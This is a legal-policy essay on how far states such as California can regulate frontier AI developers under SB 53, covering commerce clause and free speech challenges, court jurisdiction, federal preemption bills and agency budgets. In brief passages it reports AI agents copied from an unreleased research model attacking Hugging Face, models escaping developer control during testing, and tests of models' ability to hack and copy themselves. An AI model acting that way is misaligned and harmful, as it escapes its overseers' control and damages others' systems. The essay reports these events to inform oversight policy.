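SB 53 should easily pass the test for discrimination. It applies the same rules to developers in Paris, Austin and San Francisco, and most of the companies it covers are Californian. Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, accept that few state AI bills openly discriminate, but they worry that big local companies will support rules that small competitors elsewhere can't afford. That concern is reasonable in general, but SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties.

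In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) argued to a House subcommittee that a state's rules on AI training would reach beyond its borders, where its authority ends. A developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rules would change the model that everybody gets. People in other states would then live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. Frazier distinguishes the pork case by saying that "a pig is a pig", whereas a different training rule produces a different model.

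Frazier is mostly right about training, but the pork producers had made a similar point and their claim still failed. Butchers sell the parts of one pig in many states, so farmers may have to raise the whole animal to California's standard. SB 53 also sets no rules on how to train a model. It requires a large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, and Frazier accepts that states may require disclosures in particular contexts.

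SB 53's legal weakness is that its text requires no connection to California. If the state tried to enforce the law against a Norwegian laboratory that had never offered its model in California, a judge would probably block that enforcement but leave the law otherwise in force.

Writing before SB 53 became law, Perault and Ramaswamy mainly argue that laws like the original RAISE Act, Colorado's AI law and a California bill called AB 1018 impose an undue burden. They say such laws cost a lot, especially for startups, and do little for safety because they require paperwork rather than safer models. Companies also have no good way to avoid the cost. The pork producers could leave California, separate their herds or raise prices, but a company that gives its model away has no price to raise. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't keep the model out of New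 York either.

Perault and Ramaswamy's best point is the one about published weights. The pork decision partly answers it, since the Court refused to protect producers' preferred "methods of operation". They reply that a state could then end free access to AI models for the whole country. SB 53 doesn't do that, because a company can publish a safety policy and still give its model away. The argument that paperwork does little good also helps the state, because a law that requires so little probably doesn't burden commerce much.

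### Comparing the costs with the benefits

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs the industry. For AB 1018, Perault and Ramaswamy cite a legislative committee's warning that costs to California's local agencies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure is of little use for estimating the burden on interstate commerce.

Suppose SB 53 costs each of five large developers $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. Anthropic's $10 million would be about 0.05% of its annual revenue in early 2026. The pork producers claimed a cost increase of 9.2%, or $290–348 million in total, and still lost. A judge who followed Justices Sotomayor and Kagan would probably find the burden too small to need weighing.

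A judge who continued would have to put a value on safety. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $100 billion of damage in the United States, and Californians, who are about 12% of the population, would bear $12 billion of it. The law would then be worth its cost to Californians alone if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by at least:

$50 million ÷ $12 billion ≈ 0.42 percentage points, or about 1 in 240

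If the judge also counted the benefit to other Americans, a reduction of 1 in 2,000 would be enough. But *Pike* refers to local benefits, so it isn't obvious that the judge should. Nobody knows whether SB 53 lowers the risk by 1 in 240, by 1 in 2,000 or not at all, and many people would object to putting a price on the deaths. Gorsuch thought voters and their representatives should make this kind of judgment. In practice the uncertainty helps the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

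### An order to stop training in Texas

A law that let California halt training in another state would be much harder to defend. Under such a law, a California official who feared that a new model might escape its developer's control could order the developer to stop training it at a data center in Texas.

If the developer has no business in California, the order would almost certainly be invalid. If it is a Texas company that sells older models to Californians, California could probably forbid it to offer them the new one, much as the state banned the sale of certain pork. Ordering the company to stop training the model would go further, because that would also keep the model from Texans.

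The outcome is least certain if the developer has its head office in San Francisco. California could argue that it is regulating instructions that managers give inside the state. But in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty on art they sold in other states. The court held that the seller's residence in California did not connect the state closely enough to the sale. That decision came before the pork case, so it may be a weaker precedent now.

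California would have a better chance if it asked a court to stop a specific threat to its residents. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests. But Georgia had to prove the harm to a federal court and could not simply order the smelters to stop.

### Free speech and duties to disclose

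The First Amendment also protects the right of people and companies not to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use for laws that force a company to publish something. The default is strict scrutiny, which a law rarely survives because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A second standard, the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech and requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

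The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

California lost an important case over compelled reports, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in 2024. The state had required social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation, as AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) explains. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because these subjects are so politically contested, and found the law probably unconstitutional. However, the judges suggested that a state could require a company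 to publish the moderation policies it already has. The same year, the court blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the businesses would have had to give opinions about what was harmful.

The first test for an AI disclosure law is *xAI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in late December 2025, days before the law took effect.

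On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded too much. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

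xAI argues that a company that stays silent isn't engaged in commercial speech at all. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a dispute over drug prices, the company warned that states could otherwise make Hermès explain how it selects the buyers of its Birkin bags. The brief attacked the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which had upheld Oregon's power to make drug companies disclose economic information about their products.

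That dispute could matter more to SB 53 than the case about training data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the drug companies' appeal, a request it makes in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*). If the Court took the case and narrowed the definition of commercial speech, California would have to defend parts of SB 53 under strict scrutiny.

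The requirement to publish a safety framework is less open to legal challenge than some others, because a framework resembles the existing policies that the judges in *X Corp.* thought a state could make a company publish. The required summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, because the developer has to judge how dangerous its model is, much as online businesses had to judge risks to children. Sending these assessments confidentially to the state may not solve the problem, since the reports on risks to children were confidential too.

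California can reply that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product and lets the developer write that the risk is low, so it doesn't force a company to repeat the government's opinion. Weapons and cyberattacks are also less partisan subjects than hate speech, though courts have sometimes treated a purely scientific dispute as "controversial" and struck down cancer warnings for that reason.

A similar dispute over climate disclosures has reached the Ninth Circuit. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* reports that, while considering an appeal, the court paused a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks but not one on reporting emissions. This may be because emissions are closer to a plain fact, although a temporary order is weak evidence of what the court will finally decide.

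xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. This is less of a threat to SB 53, because developers can black out trade secrets in what they publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries under AB 2013. If California accepts those, xAI will have trouble showing that it must reveal anything valuable.

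### The lawsuits so far

Courts have tested the commerce argument even less than the speech argument. In April 2026 xAI sued over a Colorado law, SB 24-205, that imposed duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. xAI claimed that the law violated its freedom of speech and regulated business outside Colorado. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI's complaint described the law as applying whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place.

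The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side after an executive order directed it to challenge state AI laws. The intervention was the Trump administration's first move in court against such a law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. But in its own complaint, the department relied on equal protection, claiming that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

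No judge has decided any of these claims. On 27 April the court approved an agreement under which Colorado would not enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI would not make that request until the state had finished its detailed rules, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Colorado then replaced the law with the milder SB 26-189. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

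California has also lost a case over AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. The social media company X won in August 2025 under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts (Cahill 2026, written by X's lawyers). Section 230 would not help a developer against SB 53, which concerns the developer's own models and documents.

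| Case | State law | Result so far | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* (filed 2025) | California AB 2013, training data | Judge refused to block the law | Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November 2026 |
| *xAI v. Weiser* (filed 2026) | Colorado SB 24-205, AI discrimination | No ruling on the constitutional claims | Paused by agreement after April 2026 |
| X's case against AB 2655 (filed 2024) | California AB 2655, election deepfakes | State lost in August 2025 | On appeal in March 2026 |

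The federal campaign may have difficulty reviving the commerce argument. In *American Libraries v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on indecent online material, partly because websites could not keep New Yorkers out. Websites can now usually detect which state a visitor is in. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the executive order as at odds with how the doctrine has evolved.

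### When a state court can hear a case against a distant developer

A state can do little to enforce even a valid law against a company if the state's courts lack personal jurisdiction, or legal power, over it. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a state court can hear any claim against a company that has its charter or head office in the state. It can hear a claim against any other company only if the company has deliberately done business in the state and the claim arises from or relates to that business.

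A Chinese developer that sold subscriptions to Californians would probably meet this test in a case about its service. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian company in California over data it had allegedly collected from his phone during a purchase. It made no difference that the company treated customers in other states the same way.

California's case against the Chinese developer would be weaker if the developer only posted its model's weights online and an American company ran the model for Californians. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. California could easily sue the American host, but SB 53 doesn't apply to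 companies that only host someone else's model.

States might get around the limits on their courts' jurisdiction by requiring companies to consent to being sued. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a railroad's registration to do business there as consent to lawsuits on any subject. New York and Illinois could try adding that condition to the registration their AI laws require, but Justice Samuel Alito, who cast the deciding vote in *Mallory*, suggested that the dormant Commerce Clause might forbid such a condition. Even if a state won against a foreign developer, it might collect only from the company's U.S. assets, because foreign courts rarely enforce another government's fines.

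### Why corporate and charity law are safer

Corporate law avoids most of these problems because of the internal affairs doctrine. In *CTS v. Dynamics*, the Supreme Court rejected a commerce clause challenge to Indiana's takeover law partly because a corporation's voting rules come from only one state.

Charity law enforces a purpose the founders chose themselves. OpenAI also signed the 2025 memorandum, so it would have trouble arguing that California violated its rights by making it publish an annual report. The older laws on deception are also less open to constitutional challenge, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

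In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California's attorney general from requiring charities to reveal their major donors to his office, because this might discourage people from giving. But he had demanded the names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them. Asking one charity how it supervises a company worth more than a trillion dollars would be much easier to justify.

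## Federal attempts to displace state AI law

Congress can override a state AI law even if it is constitutional. Since 2025, Republican leaders have tried to do this through a budget bill, President Trump has tried to deter state AI laws with an executive order, and two House members have drafted a national law that would replace some of them. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had displaced a state's frontier AI statute.

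### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Courts recognize three forms of preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, leaving courts to interpret the wording. For example, a 1978 law bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this law prevented customers from challenging changes to a frequent-flyer program under Illinois's consumer fraud act, but that they could still sue the airline for breaking its own contract.

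In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with federal law. Courts treat nuclear safety this way. Field preemption does not plausibly apply to frontier AI today, because Congress has passed no binding statute on it.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court therefore blocked a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving injury suits.

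### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The ban covered laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate's version tied the ban to new broadband funds.

The ban would have affected far more than frontier models. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that it would cover laws against using AI to set rents in Colorado, San Francisco and other places, as well as parts of state privacy laws. The ban also included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

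Negotiators tried to save the ban by cutting it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later. The House version would have barred the state from enforcing that law until 2035. That autumn, House leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but that effort also failed.

### Executive Order 14365

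Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of the unspent money in a $42 billion broadband program. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

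The order did not repeal any state law, because an executive order is not one of the kinds of law that the Supremacy Clause puts above state law. It can override a state statute only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. President George W. Bush once issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling on Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because no statute or treaty authorized it.

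Federal agencies also need authority from Congress to issue regulations that preempt state law, and no statute clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission power over AI models. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That argument is right about a president acting alone but slightly too broad about agencies, because Congress could give an agency that power.

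The task force has to persuade a judge. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado's AI discrimination law, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. The funding threat is legally doubtful too. Congress can attach clear conditions to the money it gives states, but the president cannot add new ones, and the order applies its condition only as far as federal law allows. A state that badly needs the broadband money might still soften a bill to avoid a dispute.

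The order appears to remain in force. SB 53 does too, and California has not had to defend it in court.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious proposal to replace the state frontier laws with a federal one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a 269-page discussion draft, meant to gather comments before its sponsors introduced a bill.

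The draft took much of its safety section from the states. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the federal one would judge whether the framework was good enough, so a developer could fail the audit if it used only twenty easy questions to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

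The draft was also stricter than SB 53 about incidents. It counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a developer that left its framework unpublished for 90 days could owe $90 million. A California judge might count the same failure as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. State attorneys general could receive the federal incident and audit reports and ask courts to enforce the federal rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

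In exchange, section 121 would have stopped states for three years from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that California's law on training-data summaries would be preempted, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft itself makes no such distinction. Safety groups objected at once. The White House was also hard to win over, but for the opposite reason, because it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

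The sponsors followed on 23 July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would preempt state rules for AI developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but only as they relate to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. Unlike the draft, the bill has no expiry date for preemption.

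The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for that reason. In June 2026, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The bill would prevent a repeat, at least where the reason was catastrophic risk. The restriction on federal officials does not apply to states, so a state court could still order a company to stop a dangerous practice under general law.

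Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the draft, called the bill an improvement that still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

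Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. A bill would still need Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### Voluntary terms and older federal powers

While Congress debated, the administration negotiated with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The safety teams and auditors are due by 31 December. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

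The accord cannot preempt state law because it is a set of promises, not a law. If anything, it gives state attorneys general more grounds for enforcement. If a company tells the public it has hired an independent auditor when it hasn't, it has made the kind of specific false statement that California's Unfair Competition Law covers. The accord might weaken the states politically, though, because companies can now tell legislators that the federal government is already handling audits.

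The Federal Trade Commission has legal power over AI developers under a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that is much older than AI. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

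Federal and state consumer law have long applied side by side, so these demands do not stop Rob Bonta or any other state attorney general from investigating the same conduct. California can even fine a company for its first violation of state law, which the commission usually cannot do under the general ban. But a settlement with the commission would bind a company nationwide, often for 20 years. If a state court later ordered something incompatible with the settlement, the company could argue conflict preemption.

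### Which state powers would survive the June draft

The draft never became a bill in its original form, but its wording helps show how much state power depends on AI-specific statutes. Section 121 expressly spared laws of general applicability, common-law remedies and rules for activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. The table applies the text of the draft and of the later bill to each basis of authority.

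| Basis of authority | Example | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Delaware's duties for directors | Stands | Stands |
| Headquarters | California employment law and court jurisdiction | Stands | Stands |
| Charitable assets | The 2025 memorandum with OpenAI | Stands | Probably stands |
| Sales in the state | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Mostly suspended for three years | Mostly displaced, with no end date |
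| Sales in the state | Chatbot reminders for minors (SB 243) | Probably stands | Stands |
| Harm in the state | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Stands | Stands, but some remedies could fall |

Delaware's corporate law is the safest from federal displacement. Directors' duties apply to every kind of company, so they do not specifically regulate AI development. OpenAI's charter clause on safety and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would survive for the same reason. But Delaware could not have required every frontier developer it charters to have a safety committee with a veto over releases. Such a committee would decide, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds, and the draft defined development to include that decision.

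California courts would keep jurisdiction over companies based in the state, and the state's ordinary employment law would remain in force, but a special rule for training runs managed from San Francisco would be preempted.

Charity supervision would survive too. The law that requires a charity's directors to protect its purpose also applies to hospitals and museums, and the 2025 memorandum is an agreement, not a "law or regulation". The FRONTIER Act is a little riskier for Bonta because it also reaches any "order, or other requirement" about disclosing catastrophic-risk policies to a state. OpenAI might argue that its quarterly meetings with his office are such a requirement. He could answer that charity law does not target AI developers and that, as in *Wolens*, he is holding a company to terms it accepted.

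The draft would have had the most effect on the safety statutes, though it would not clearly have displaced every duty in SB 53. The framework requirement covers how a developer assesses a model before release, so it almost certainly regulates development. Developers publish a transparency report when they release a model, so California could argue that publishing it is an activity "upon" deployment. That argument might save the requirement to disclose basic facts about languages and intended uses, but probably not the requirement to summarize earlier risk tests. A duty to report the theft of a released model's weights might also survive, but a duty to report an escape during testing would not.

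California could perhaps have kept its reports on the use of models that a company uses only internally, if giving a model to the company's own staff counted as deployment. The draft's general definition of deployment required making a model available to a third party, but section 121 had its own definition, which did not.

States could not have avoided preemption under the draft just by calling a development rule a sales rule. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law already controlled how slaughterhouses operated, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban functioned as a command about how to operate. Bullock expects courts to treat a rule as regulating development if a company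 can realistically comply only by changing how it trains a model.

On that reading, the draft would also have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some states' chatbot rules for children. SB 243's required reminders seem more likely to have survived, because an operator can add them in the app without retraining the model. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this doubt because it expressly exempts laws that protect minors. It would also not displace California's training-data law, since the summaries that law requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

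The two texts also differ on whistleblowers. The draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, and it might have suspended California's protection for staff who warn of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, but it does not preempt the states' protections.

Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would survive both texts, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to any business. But if he could not enforce SB 53, he probably could not use a violation of it to prove an "unlawful" practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI might also resist a court order to hire an outside expert or report every escape, since the bill covers audits and incident reports. An order to isolate its tests properly would fall outside those areas.

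Even these general laws could have been preempted. Section 121 said only that nothing "in this section" preempted them, so a company could still have argued conflict preemption based on another part of the law, as Honda did in *Geier*. If federal regulators deliberately let developers choose among several testing methods, a state judge might not be able to require a particular one. The FRONTIER Act also makes licensed auditors immune from nearly all claims by people harmed by a model they audited.

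A preempted law usually stays on the books, so California, for example, could probably have resumed enforcing SB 53 once the three years ended. But the state would have lost three years of enforcement, and perhaps the chance to punish earlier violations.

### One national rule or a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI risks cross state lines and that developers need one standard (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Obernolte's office says their bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). So far the patchwork is a fairly weak reason for preemption, because California, New York and Illinois use the same definitions and a company can meet their different reporting deadlines by following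 the shortest one.

Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, arguing that the federal government can do things the states can't. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical regulations. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, and the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. Under a federal licensing system, the government could revoke a lenient auditor's license.

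That argument supports a federal law, but it doesn't justify preventing states from adding to it. Congress could set a floor that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft instead turned the states' floor into a "federal ceiling", Roll Call reported.

The main advantage of a federal floor is that states could still act if Congress neglected the issue. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and many states have set much higher minimums. Bullock likewise worries that the June draft could lock in 2026 rules while models become more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act lets officials strengthen the requirements for safety frameworks, but they can only raise, not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies it covers.

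A state's minimum wage applies only to workers in that state, but an AI developer usually has one safety framework for the whole world. If Congress required an annual audit as a floor and Illinois required a monthly one, the developer would in practice follow the Illinois rule everywhere. The strictest state would therefore set the national rule for anything a company cannot vary by state. Whether that is a defect depends partly on whether the stricter rule makes models safer or only raises costs.

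Bullock's compromise would displace state rules only where Congress imposes a comparable federal duty. That would leave states free to act on risks Congress had ignored and spare companies two sets of audits on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act comes close, but it makes the displacement permanent. Adding the June draft's three-year limit would force Congress to review the results before renewing the arrangement.

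## Where state power fits the risks and where it does not

Even if Congress does not intervene, a state may be badly placed to govern a technology that people use worldwide. Its officials face a jurisdictional mismatch when their decisions affect people and places beyond their power, knowledge and accountability. Whether any authority is well placed depends on whether it can reach the company, whether it can learn and understand what it needs to know, and whether the people it answers to bear the consequences of its bad decisions.

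### The economics of spillovers

The economist Wallace Oates studied a similar problem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He showed that local governments can serve people at least as well as a uniform national policy if a central government cannot provide the service more cheaply and the service has no spillovers, or effects on people elsewhere. Snow plowing comes close to meeting both conditions. Buffalo needs many more plows than Atlanta, and neither city's decision affects the other.

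Frontier AI safety meets neither condition. Checking whether a model can help design a pathogen takes the same few specialists for one state as for fifty. A safer model also protects people in Ohio and Kenya, who pay nothing for California's work.

A state can regulate too little when much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. California produces roughly 4% of the world's economic output. Suppose a rule would cost Californians $500 million a year and prevent $10 billion a year in expected damage, spread across the world in proportion to economic output. Californians would avoid only about $400 million of that damage, so a legislature that counted only the effects on its own residents would reject the rule, even though its total benefit would be 20 times its cost.

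But Oates was comparing local governments with a central government willing to act. His theory suggests that Congress, or several countries together, should handle catastrophic AI risk, but it gives California little reason to stop while neither acts. In later work, he also saw value in local experiments because other governments can learn from them.

### Four hard cases

A state's power over a developer varies a lot with the situation. In these four cases, at least one of the five bases of authority fails.

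| Case | Basis of authority that works | Basis that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside the company | Headquarters and incorporation, plus charitable assets at OpenAI | Sales in the state |
| Training in another state or country | Headquarters and incorporation, plus sales for disclosure duties | Harm in the state, before anything has gone wrong |
| A foreign model that Californians download | Harm in the state, mainly against local users of the model | Incorporation, headquarters, charitable assets and usually sales |
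| A risk whose evidence is classified | Headquarters and sales, but only to reach the company | None gives the state the evidence |

A company's most dangerous model may be one it does not sell. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model.

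California can regulate an internal model if the company has its headquarters there. New York's RAISE Act also covers internal models, as Mintz (2026) notes, but only those with some tie to the state. A model that engineers in San Francisco train and run on servers in Texas might fall outside the act. But if staff in the company's New York office also used the model, the state could argue that the company was operating it there "in part".

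California has a harder time learning what the internal model can do. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models, but the California Legislature removed that requirement. Developers now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Outside researchers cannot check these summaries, so the state would have to rely on its own staff or a whistleblower to identify poor testing.

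A state keeps much of its power over a developer that trains its models in another state. Delaware's rules for directors apply to a company incorporated there wherever its computers are, and a San Francisco company must answer a California subpoena about a training run in Texas. But California's inspectors have no right to enter the Texas data center. If the data center were in the United Arab Emirates, they would need that government's permission.

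A state has physical power over the data centers within its borders. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to the construction of large data centers, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Such an order can keep a data center out of New York, but the developer can train the same model in Ohio. Officials in the host state may know how much electricity a data center uses without knowing anything about the model being trained there.

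State power is weakest when a foreign developer with no local office posts a model online for anyone to download. California's courts may have no jurisdiction over the developer, and SB 53 exempts an American company that only hosts the model. California could still sue a local business that used the model carelessly or prosecute someone who used it for a crime.

The developer's own government may not fill the gap. China makes providers of public AI services register their models and pass a security assessment, but its rules mostly concern content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety before release. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack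 and to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results, and California has no practical way to demand them.

California could run its own tests on a Chinese model whose weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can examine such a model. Federal testers did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. So California might know more about the Chinese model than about an internal OpenAI model and still be able to do less about it. The state could warn hospitals and stop its own agencies from using the Chinese model, but it could not remove copies from thousands of private computers.

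Classified evidence creates the opposite problem. Suppose government nuclear scientists find that a California company's model gives accurate help with bomb design. SB 53 applies to the company and requires it to assess this kind of risk, but federal officials decide who may see the scientists' findings. Some state officials hold security clearances, but they could not quote the findings in a lawsuit or use them to explain a new rule to legislators. If federal scientists briefed the company, it would know more about the danger than the state regulating it.

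### What the agencies have to work with

Governor Gavin Newsom's proposed 2026–27 budget gave the Office of Emergency Services $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Two of those positions and $618,000 were for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget included slightly more, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The SB 53 money was to set up systems for receiving incident reports and the confidential summaries.

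The office has some relevant experience, since it oversees the state's cybersecurity center and its network for assessing threats. Its record with complicated technology is less reassuring. It once expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022. The state has spent $456.6 million on the project since 2019 and now expects to finish it in 2030.

The budget proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the California Department of Justice to implement SB 53, out of 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for the whole department. For comparison, the department asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to handle one or two illegal online gambling lawsuits at a time, and expected each to last about three years. A case about an AI developer's safety tests would probably need more people.

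The department can also pay for consumer cases from a fund that receives penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state borrowed $280 million from that fund for its general budget, and the committee's staff expected the balance to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28.

California proposed a total of ten positions and about $2.8 million a year for SB 53. That may be enough to receive reports and investigate one company, but not to test the models of five large developers.

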